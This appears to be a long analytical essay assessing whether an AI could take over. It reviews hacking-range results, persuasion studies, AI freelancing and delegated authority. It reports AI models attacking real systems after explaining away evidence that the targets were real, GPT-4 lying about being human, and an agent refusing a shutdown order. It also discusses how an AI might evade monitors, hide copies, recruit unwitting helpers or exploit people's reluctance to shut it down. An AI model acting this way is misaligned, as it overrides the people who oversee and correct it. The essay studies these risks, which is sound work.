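Companies use computers to control power stations, water plants, railways and factories, so an AI with access to those computers could affect the physical world without a body. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had beaten one simulated company network. In 2026, a newer version became the first model to beat a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. In November, Geller (2026) described AI's discovery of widespread flaws in internet-connected devices as a sign that critical infrastructure remains weak, in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI-powered attacks on such infrastructure within two years, according to its statement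 *Cyber chief*.

But operators keep some equipment off the internet and can run some equipment by hand. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Staff drove to the substations, closed the circuit breakers by hand and restored power within hours. Utilities that have replaced their manual controls or retired the people who knew how to use them would take longer to restore power.

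Keeping a system off the internet can also fail to protect it. The Stuxnet program damaged around a thousand centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant after somebody carried it in, although the plant's control systems were not connected to the internet. An AI could reach an isolated system through a helper, or by infecting something that workers would later bring inside, but this would be slower and take more resources than a purely online attack.

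Stopping a machine is also much easier than making it do something useful. An intruder who can shut down a chemical plant cannot necessarily make it produce a new compound, which would require different ingredients, equipment and staff. An AI that runs in data centres also needs the electricity grid at least as much as people do. Access to infrastructure would therefore be more useful to an AI for threatening people than for replacing them, at least until it had its own power supplies.

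### What the network tests of December 2026 showed

The best recent test of AI hacking comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates leading models. Its researchers build "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to break into without human help. In earlier ranges, they deliberately left a route for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range with stronger security and no planted route. The range represents a fictional company that does sensitive research.

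| OpenAI model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and its chief executive had expected it to hold "for a lot longer", according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The models also did original security research during the runs, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. The NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which tells every organisation to reconsider its risks.

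The conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, notes that the range had automated protection but no people or AI systems responding to the attack, and lacked recent months' security updates. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, roughly as if an intruder already had a foothold. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a small network is easier to search but has fewer ways in.

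Twelve successes in twelve attempts are good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is above 78%. They are much weaker evidence about other networks, since all 12 attempts were on the same one. The test also does not show whether the model could have stayed hidden from a security team for 15 hours. AISI nevertheless described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could improve them.

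*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by the AI security company Irregular, reports that the model succeeded every time on individual network-attack tasks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its success at finding and exploiting flaws was 100%, up from 85% for the older model, but its score for evading detection was 52%, up from 51%. Irregular considered GPT-6 Astra a meaningful risk to real systems but did not see it succeed against fully hardened targets. If these results hold more widely, models have been getting better at breaking into systems but not much better at avoiding detection, and a takeover that depends on secret preparation would require both abilities.

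AISI's result supports OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for hacking. One way for a model to reach that level is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. The standard is absolute, so many models could meet it at once. Bostrom's hacking superpower is relative to everyone else, including defenders who have the same models, so a test without defenders cannot measure it.

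At $168 an attempt, a price no skilled human team could have matched, an attacker could make almost 6,000 attempts for $1 million. Even if real defences reduced the success rate to 1%, the attacker would get into about 60 organisations, although the thousands of failures would probably alert people.

### Models that entered real systems

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had broken into real systems that nobody had meant them to touch, at three outside organisations, during security tests. The company found a fourth case in August. All four involved exercises from the same outside partner. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the exercises and left them connected.

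In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository used by Python programmers, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. The case shows on a small scale how a network can multiply the effects of a single action. The model gained credentials and information, but it failed to obtain money to pay for a phone number.

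Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In its September assessment, however, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way, by explaining away evidence that the systems were real, and had acted recklessly, by pursuing the task even when this could do harm. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with stronger hints that the targets were real, the model's behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, assuming that the exercise allowed this. An internal research model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but it carried on in most reruns.

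None of this was a bid for control. Anthropic found no coordination between copies, no attempt to hide the evidence and no goal beyond the exercise. A system that wanted lasting power would have tried to keep its access. One reason for caution about the model's openness is that Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer.

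The incidents still matter for the leverage argument, which concerns what a system can reach, whatever its reasons. Mythos 5 tried to get a phone number only because the next step required one, a small example of the instrumental reasoning Bostrom described. A model with a much larger task and the same recklessness might collect much more. In a simulated version of the case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still did so about 30% of the time.

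Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. That is probably right, but isolation sometimes fails. Earlier in July, OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes the misconfigured tests from a case in which AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. Useful AI agents often need the internet, so developers cannot simply keep all of them offline.

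### Attacks by people who use AI

Criminals and governments are already using AI to attack real, defended organisations. On November 24, 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in such attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used AI agents that work fast, search exhaustively and cost little to run. But the agency saw no new kinds of weakness and no ability that a typical attacker would otherwise lack. It thought good security practice could prevent nearly all the attacks. The agents were also noisy and so easy to detect, though later ones may be quieter.

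This finding supports the claim that AI makes hacking cheaper, but not the stronger claim that an AI could break into any system. However, the NCSC was describing attackers who mostly used cheap open models or resold access, while AISI was testing one of the world's strongest models with its safeguards off. The two results are consistent if the best models are several months ahead of the ones criminals can easily get.

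An AI might also gain a foothold through the speed and scale of its attacks, without inventing new methods. Many organisations have survived with weak security because nobody had the time to attack them. An attacker that can try every organisation could find the weaknesses in each, such as a forgotten password. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to change the speed and scale of attacks more than the attackers' goals.

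### Patching and monitoring

Connection helps defenders as well. A company can send a repair to millions of computers as easily as an attacker can send malware, and both can use AI to find flaws. By November 2026, large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the project behind the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers use, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. Geller (2026) reports in *Wiz uses AI to find vulnerabilities in railroads* that Wiz, a Google-owned security company, offered free AI scanning to all operators of critical infrastructure.

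Defenders may also get the best models first, since developers can share them with trusted security teams before release. If the defenders then found and fixed every serious flaw, an equally capable attacker would have nothing left to exploit, but they would have to be extremely thorough. Suppose a network has 1,000 flaws, any one of which would let an intruder in, and an attacker has a 50% chance of finding each. If defenders fix 990, the attacker still has a 99.9% chance of finding at least one of the remaining ten. If they fix 999, the chance falls to 50%.

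A repair also protects only the machines whose owners install it. Microsoft had released one two months before WannaCry, but hundreds of thousands of computers still lacked it. Some old equipment no longer gets repairs from its makers. Rushing repairs is risky too. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded thousands of flights. Dave Chismon of the NCSC argued in September 2026 that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. An attacker whose AI makes a mistake can try again, but a hospital whose defensive AI makes one may lose its own systems. He therefore expected AI to favour attackers for now. The NCSC reported that record numbers of repairs came out over the summer without a matching rise in attacks, but that attacks then rose in the autumn.

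Monitoring can catch an intruder even if defenders haven't found every flaw in advance, because an intruder usually has to take many steps and any of them might give it away. One of AISI's earlier ranges needed 32 steps. If defenders had an independent 5% chance of noticing each step, they would notice at least one 81% of the time. It therefore matters a lot that nobody was watching the harder range. An AI could respond to monitoring by taking fewer steps or moving slowly, and noticing an intruder helps only if somebody acts before it has finished.

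Anthropic's experience shows that monitoring can be uneven. The company found that its newer monitors, which block harmful actions as they happen, would have caught the behaviour reliably. A monitor that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case. The model insisted in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, and the monitor would have treated the situation as one. The fourth incident happened in January 2026 and went unnoticed until August, although the evidence was in Anthropic's records. The company eventually searched 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. An AI would be harder to catch if it kept no such records or could alter them.

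### Disconnection and shutdown

People can also cut the connection or switch off the computers. This is more practical against a large model than against a small malicious program that might be on any laptop. Each copy of a large model needs racks of specialised chips and a lot of electricity and cooling, and owners know where most of these chips are. A government could order the data centres in its territory to close without understanding what the AI was planning.

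An order to close all large data centres would interrupt banking, logistics, hospitals and government at once, and the engineers trying to restart them would lose many of their usual means of communication. Failures at single companies have already caused widespread disruption. In May 2021, after criminals attacked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, the company shut its pipeline for about five days as a precaution, and filling stations across the south-eastern United States ran out of fuel. In July 2022, a failed update at the Canadian network operator Rogers cut off more than 12 million customers for about a day. Debit payments stopped across the country, and some people could not reach the emergency services.

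An AI could avoid a shutdown without physically preventing it if people hesitated because of the damage a shutdown would cause. The authorities would probably have to decide on incomplete evidence, and people would not easily forgive an official who shut down the economy over a false alarm. Meanwhile the AI might be copying itself to another country whose government saw no reason to act. People who rely on a widely useful AI would also argue for keeping it on. If AIs had what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", servers that they control and can protect from interference, people could not shut them down at all.

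These replies are strongest against a complete and permanent shutdown, which defenders may not need. They could disconnect one laboratory, stop a single model from running, or close the clusters of AI chips while leaving ordinary servers on. Each of these is much less disruptive, especially early, before the AI has copied itself or businesses depend on it. Operators can also limit the disruption in advance by keeping manual controls, offline backups and staff who have practised using them. But a narrow shutdown works only if defenders know where the copies are, and an AI with stolen credentials and a week's head start might have put one somewhere they would not think to look.

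## What an AI could gain through people and money

An AI with full internet access cannot collect a parcel or connect a pipe. Bostrom thinks this matters little, because people could do such things for it. The next table lists five ways an AI might get people to do them.

| Route | What the AI does | What it requires from people |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Changes what someone believes or wants | They have to listen and find it convincing |
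| Hiring | Pays someone to do a task | They have to accept the job, perhaps without knowing who the customer is |
| Trade | Buys and sells goods, services or investments | Sellers, buyers and banks have to deal with it, or with someone acting for it |
| Advice | Recommends a decision | They have to ask, and then usually follow the answer |
| Delegated authority | Makes decisions itself | An owner or manager has to give it access and leave that access in place |

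An AI that fails to gain power by one route may succeed by another. A worker who dislikes the AI's goals may still take its money, and a manager can let it run a warehouse without ever talking to it.

### What the persuasion experiments found

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion. In these, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of about nine minutes. On average, the models moved them 9.4 points further than a control group. A follow-up on one model found that between 36% and 42% of its effect remained after a month.

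The models were most persuasive when their instructions told them to give plenty of facts and evidence. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, while tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. Extra training also helped. A small open model that chose the most promising of at least 12 replies at each turn became about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. The most persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce more false claims, although telling one model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive.

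*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports similar effects from experiments during real election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland, in which a model argued for one of the two leading candidates. PsyPost reports that the American conversations lasted about six minutes and moved support by nearly four points out of 100, and that about a third of the shift remained weeks later. The initial shift was larger than a typical video advertisement achieves. But the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, and a voter outside the experiment could close the window.

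Advertisements are a low standard for persuasiveness. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders who could win cash prizes. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The next table gives the average change in agreement with a policy, relative to a non-political chat.

| Persuader | Change in agreement (points) |
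|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | About 10 |
| AI without those limits | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and in the coached round could practise against the AI that had beaten them. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average.

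The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from volume. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to a similar pace and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Without these limits, it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 under them. Listeners were also poor at spotting false claims.

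When the researchers contacted 2,782 of the participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

A takeover would depend on what people do, which is only loosely related to what they say on a survey. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, in which AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. The study found no correlation between the effects on attitudes and the effects on behaviour, so an AI that is better at changing people's minds may not be better at getting them to act. In a comparison with canvassers, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers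 raised it by about 7. These were small gifts from unexpected money, so they are weak evidence that an AI could persuade people to risk their jobs or freedom.

All of these researchers paid people to have a conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a general assistant and randomly assigned 3,160 American voters to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's assistant quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary assistant, and one of those groups also had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

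Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no vote, these shifts would be one percentage point and 21 percentage points. The covert assistant found a chance to raise the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create openings. Those who did see it still changed their opinions much less than people in the open conversation, probably because a passing remark is weaker than a sustained argument. Users also rated the covert assistant as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

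### Bostrom's social manipulation and the question of a ceiling

Bostrom's AI needs social manipulation to recruit helpers, escape confinement and sway governments, but the experiments mostly measure the average change in opinion among strangers. Velez and colleagues found that most people rarely discuss politics with a chatbot, which would make it harder for an AI to shift a whole electorate in secret. They cite Anthropic figures showing that about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude during one week in September 2026 concerned elections or voting.

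Recruiting a helper requires far less, because the AI can choose anyone who will agree. If it contacts a million people and each has a one in 100,000 chance of agreeing to do something seriously wrong, it should expect ten recruits. But if only one in a thousand of the other 999,990 people reports the approach, the authorities receive about a thousand reports. A more perceptive AI could avoid many of these by approaching only people who seem receptive, but current models' success doesn't come from that kind of perceptiveness, since personal information helps them so little.

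The best-known evidence on whether an AI could persuade a particular person, such as the engineer who controls its internet access, is informal. Starting in 2002, Yudkowsky played a confined AI in a series of text conversations with people who had resolved not to let it out. He won three of five games but kept the transcripts secret. The results suggest that a firm intention to refuse is a weak safeguard, but they are limited evidence about a real laboratory, because the players knew that nothing terrible would follow and a real engineer might also need a colleague's approval.

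There may be a limit to how far any argument can move people. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, multiplying a model's training computation by ten added about 1.6 points of persuasion. At that rate, adding another 30 points through computation alone would take about 19 tenfold increases, and nobody could build a model that large. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would achieve 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who started out opposed. The newer models that faced the debaters and canvassers a year later did no better. The two sets of experiments used different issues and participants, so this is only weak evidence that persuasion has levelled off.

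A limit on how much short political conversations can persuade people would not apply to every kind of influence. An AI that someone has talked to every day for two years might influence them much more than a stranger does in fifteen minutes, and nobody has run a randomized experiment that long. An AI can also get its way without changing anyone's values, by forging instructions to an employee who wants to obey their manager or bribing one who wants the money. However, most people hear more than one side of an important question, and the other side may have its own AI. To have Bostrom's social manipulation superpower, an AI would have to be better at manipulating people than everyone else's systems are at warning them, which experiments with a single persuader cannot test.

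### Earning money

An AI with money can get people to cooperate without persuading them of anything. The best measure of whether AI could earn money honestly is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 240 freelance projects that human professionals had already completed, such as designing a product, animating an advertisement or drawing a floor plan. The average project took the professional 29 hours and cost $633, though the median price was $200. An AI gets the client's instructions and files. Human judges then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The AI's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good as the professional's.

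In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for the new model, about twice that of GPT-6 Astra. The next table shows each agent's expected earnings per attempt if its successes were spread evenly over cheap and expensive projects.

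| Best agent | Score | Expected payment per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | $16 |
| Mid-2026 (Fable 5) | 15.8% | $100 |
| November 2026 (Fable 5.2) | 41.3% | $261 |

The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project. If it had spent all of that, it would have lost about $50 per attempt on average. With the same budget, Fable 5.2 would make an average profit of about $110. On a project at the median price, its expected payment would be only $83, so it would still lose money. Within a year, AI freelancing went from unprofitable to plausibly profitable on the more expensive projects. The profit would shrink as other people's AIs bid for the same projects and pushed prices down.

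The index covers only some kinds of remote work, so a score of 41.3% does not mean that AI can do 41.3% of remote jobs. It includes 23 of the 64 categories on the freelance platform Upwork and leaves out work that requires physical presence, conversation with the client or a long wait for results. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) note that the index leans towards visual and audio projects, because judges can assess those by looking and listening. Each project also comes with everything the worker needs, while employees often have to work out what their manager wants. Brand and Burnham expect high scores to mean that professionals delegate more tasks to AI and spend more time checking the results.

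Checking an AI's work can be difficult. One project asked for a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 made a crude model and used an image generator to produce an attractive picture that was not based on the model. A client who looked only at the picture might have paid. Across the index, an automated judge gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, but human judges accepted only 6.3% of its work.

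Running a business requires more than finishing set projects. In the first phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude ran a small shop in the company's office. The shop lost money, and employees talked Claude into selling tungsten cubes well below cost. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that the shop became profitable in its second phase, with better models and tools, though people could still manipulate it. In another Anthropic experiment, *Project Deal*, AI agents bought and sold belongings for employees, making offers and closing deals without consulting them. In one of the four runs, the employees actually exchanged the goods.

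The start-up Andon Labs went further by giving an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit from a shop in San Francisco, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours, and interviewed and hired staff. It also made mistakes with their schedules and ordered far too much. *AI Agent Runs San Francisco Store as Autonomous Boss*, on the news summary site Particle.news, gives early figures of about $2,000 in sales against $15,000 spent on stock. Luna could do nearly everything a shop manager does, but not yet well enough to make a profit.

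### Spending it, and the checks in the way

An AI with steady earnings could rent computers to run more copies of itself, buy equipment, commission laboratory work, or pay lawyers and lobbyists. It might also buy shares in companies that have what it needs, which would give it factories and staff that already work together.

But the law generally does not treat an AI as a person, so it needs a person or company to own property, sign contracts and employ people for it. Andon Labs signed the lease on Luna's shop, according to Blooloop. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that the company also legally employs the two people Luna chose. Banks are another check, because they have to identify their customers, find out who owns or controls a company that opens an account, and report suspicious payments.

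An AI could get around these checks with a human partner who owns the company on paper, or with a false identity. Cryptocurrency lets it hold money without a bank, though it would usually need an exchange or a willing seller to turn that money into equipment. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that American law might allow a company with no human members, whose founding agreement requires it to follow the decisions of software. It is unclear whether courts would accept this. These checks resemble the ones money launderers face, which catch some people and miss many others. They work better against a business that grows large quickly than against a modest one that pays its taxes.

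An AI that gathered a very large sum of money might not be able to keep it. In the *Superintelligence 8* reading-group discussion, one participant worried about an AI that traded shares so well that it gathered trillions of dollars. Another replied that the world would close its stock markets before it let one trader dominate them. That is probably true if everyone can see the AI winning. Shares and bank balances are useful only while courts, banks and sellers honour them, and a government can freeze them within hours. To protect its wealth, an AI would have to spend the money on things that are harder to take back, such as computers in several countries or a business that people depend on for their income.

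### Helpers who talk, and helpers who don't know

Anyone an AI recruits can go to the police, sell the story or try to blackmail the AI. Recruits also risk prison, which gives them a reason to confess early. The risk of exposure grows quickly with the number of helpers. If each helper who knows the plan has a 1% chance per year of revealing it, the secret has a 90% chance of lasting a year with ten helpers, but only a 37% chance with a hundred.

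The usual reply is that most helpers would not need to know the plan, or even that they were working for an AI. During the Second World War, tens of thousands of people helped enrich uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and most did not know it was for a bomb. An AI could divide a project in the same way, with one firm making a part, another delivering it and a third renting out the building. These people would have no secret to reveal, and the threat of prosecution would not deter them, because they would think they were doing ordinary work.

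AI agents can already post tasks and pay people to do them on RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026 and advertises more than 787,000 profiles of people for hire. In *Hire a human*, Pérez Colomé (2026) describes a listing that offered €9 for someone to walk slowly in circles in front of Porto's city hall for ten minutes and film it. Somebody did it, although the listing gave no reason. A researcher who examined 779 listings found that 87% were labeled "human" and 72 came from AI agents, but the labels can't be verified from public data. For now, people mostly use the site to hire other people, but it shows that some workers will take a harmless-looking job without asking who wants it done.

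AI systems do not always say that they are AIs. In a 2023 test, GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out robots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. Researchers had helped GPT-4 use the site, so it was not acting independently. According to Particle.news, Luna told job applicants that it was an AI when they asked, but did not always mention it otherwise.

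Dividing up the work has limits, because somebody has to put the parts together and may see what they make. Suppliers of dangerous materials often have to ask what a customer wants them for. Platforms such as RentAHuman hold payments until the work is complete, which leaves a record that investigators could follow from one errand to the next. Oak Ridge also had fences, guards and government backing, so its managers did not have to worry that a curious worker would call the police. Unwitting helpers therefore answer the objection well when the tasks are ordinary, such as setting up servers in a rented building, but much less well when the finished product would alarm any expert who saw it.

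### Authority that people hand over

An AI may not need to recruit people secretly if they openly put it in charge. People already give AI a lot of work. OpenAI counted 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025, and more than a billion people now use AI. Google said in October 2024 that AI generated over a quarter of its new code, which engineers then reviewed. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories. Anthropic advertises Fable 5.2 as able to work for days on loosely defined engineering problems while directing more than a thousand other agents.

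Much of this work gives the AI little authority, because a person still decides what to build and whether to use it. People also remain careful about some decisions. In the September sample, only about one in 10,000 American conversations with Claude asked for a recommendation on how to vote. But people can easily hand over decisions along with the work without noticing. Suppose a company's agents write 100,000 lines of code a day and a careful engineer can check 500 lines an hour. Checking everything would take 25 engineers working eight hours each. If the company has five, its managers can still reject any change, but they will approve most of the code without knowing what is in it.

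An AI's advice can turn into authority. A minister who weighs an AI's recommendation before following it has still made the decision. But if the recommendations keep turning out well and there are too many to examine, the minister may end up approving them without review. An AI that advised a few hundred such people could have more influence than one that argued with millions of voters.

An AI that gains authority this way uses passwords its owner gave it, so security software that looks for intruders has nothing to find. It doesn't need a false identity, because the company signs its contracts and pays its bills. It also doesn't have to deceive anyone at the start, which is why Karnofsky thought an AI might do best by behaving well. While the AI does what its owners want, the power is really theirs. If its aims differ from theirs, or later come to differ, the danger is that it already has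 the access an intruder would have to steal.

In principle, owners can take this authority back at any time. Anthropic once suspended all access to Claude Fable 5, apologised to its customers for the disruption and later restored access. The customers could use other models in the meantime, so the case shows only that withdrawal is easy when there is a substitute. Withdrawal becomes harder as a company loses the employees who used to do the work, and as its systems come to depend on code that no human has read. Competition also discourages it, because a company that withdrew its AI on a vague suspicion would have to compete with rivals that had kept theirs. Lichtenberg reports that Lukas Petersson, who co-founded Andon Labs, said at a Fortune conference that established companies should fear new ones with practically no human staff. Petersson advised them to let an AI run a shadow copy of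 their business to see how close it comes to replacing them.

During a test at Fortune magazine, a staff member told another Andon Labs agent to shut itself down and return control to a human, and it refused. The refusal may be less alarming than it sounds, because the staff had set out to trick the agent, and one of them had sent it a forged letter to make a request look official. But an agent that obeyed everyone who told it to stop would be useless, so its owners have to decide in advance who can give that order and make sure the order works without the agent's cooperation.

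The time people take to hand over authority limits this route more than any law does. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that companies need years to reorganise around a new technology, and an AI that became superintelligent within days could use only the access people had already granted. Delegation therefore matters most in a slow or moderate takeoff, but it could also make a fast one more dangerous. A company might give its agents control of its money, computers and suppliers while they are no cleverer than its staff, then install a far more capable model in the same position through an ordinary software update.

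## How far energy, factories and experiments slow it down

The leverage argument's fifth premise is that limits of energy and materials do not stop a superintelligence from gaining control. A critic can object that a faster mind speeds up only the thinking in a project. A company can install a more capable model in minutes, but power stations and chip plants take years to build. Concrete would harden no faster, and nobody knows whether a new alloy will crack until someone has strained it for months. A machine that thought a million times faster than we do would therefore spend nearly all its time waiting for physical work to finish. Meanwhile, people could notice what it was building and stop it.

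The need for power stations, factories and experiments would mostly delay a superintelligence, rather than permanently limit what it can do, as the speed of light does. A ten-year delay would hardly matter to Bostrom's wise singleton, which has no opponents, but it could decide a contest between a system and people who are able to switch it off.

### How much a faster mind speeds up a project

Let f be the share of a project's time that nothing can shorten, and let s be how many times faster the rest becomes. Then

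speedup = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much extra processors speed up a program when some of its steps have to run one after another. Suppose a project takes ten years, one of which is spent waiting for tests, so f = 0.1. A mind a million times faster would cut the other nine years to about five minutes, but the year of waiting would remain, so the whole project would be about ten times faster. The next table gives the speedup for other values of f.

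| Share that nothing can shorten (f) | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 1,000 times faster | Rest 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 500 | 999 |

If f is 10%, a mind a million times faster than ours is hardly more useful than one a thousand times faster. This seriously weakens any argument that infers how quickly a superintelligence could conquer the world from how fast it thinks alone.

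But f can change. Suppose the year of waiting consists of twelve month-long tests, each depending on the result of the one before. A better designer might need only three tests, so the project would take three months and the speedup would be 40. A better designer could also reduce waiting by running tests side by side or getting more out of old data. How much waiting can be avoided depends on the field, so no single value of f describes technology as a whole.

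### Electricity and chips

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a 2026 report by the International Energy Agency (IEA). That is an average of 55 gigawatts. The IEA expects them to use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. That means growth of about 14% a year. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) gives a slightly higher forecast, roughly 1,000 TWh, from the agency's November outlook. The IEA expects the electricity use of data centres built for AI to triple between 2025 and 2030.

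Money alone does not remove the delays. The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects 75% more in 2026. But AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, which the IEA expects to remain in short supply until at least the end of 2027. Manufacturers are also struggling to keep up with orders for gas turbines, which rose 70% in 2025. Grid connections are slow too, so some American developers plan to generate their own electricity from gas. They would need to install 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the site uses, because they need a reliable supply and AI computers' demand swings sharply.

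The electricity an AI already has limits how much thinking it can do. A site that draws one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, could power about 670,000 H100 chips if each takes 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling. At full efficiency, the chips would do about 6.7×10^20 calculations per second. The number of copies of the AI they could run depends on how much computing each copy needs, and estimates of that differ enormously.

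Karnofsky assumed 10^14 calculations per second for an AI that could do any remote job. Other writers start from estimates of the brain's computing speed. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, puts it at about 10^16 calculations per second. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, put it at 10^20 to 10^21.

| Calculations per second for one copy | Source of the figure | Copies on a one-gigawatt site |
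|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | Karnofsky | 6.7 million |
| 10^16 | Takahashi | 67,000 |
| 10^20 | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, lower figure | 7 |

Present models are much closer to the top row. A model with a trillion parameters fits on two servers of eight H100s each, so the site could hold about 42,000 loaded copies. Each copy can work on many tasks at once. If each handled 50, the site would be doing about two million tasks at a time. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expected a similar number in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He wrote that the computers used to train a powerful AI could run millions of instances of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

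So the first superintelligence could have enough electricity for a very large workforce, but electricity would limit how quickly that workforce could grow. At two million tasks per gigawatt, one AI worker for each of the world's five billion people of working age would take 2,500 gigawatts, roughly 70% of the world's present electricity. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently dropped at least tenfold a year. If that continued for two more years, the 2,500 gigawatts would fall to 25. But people have used much of the energy saved so far on harder tasks, some of which take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

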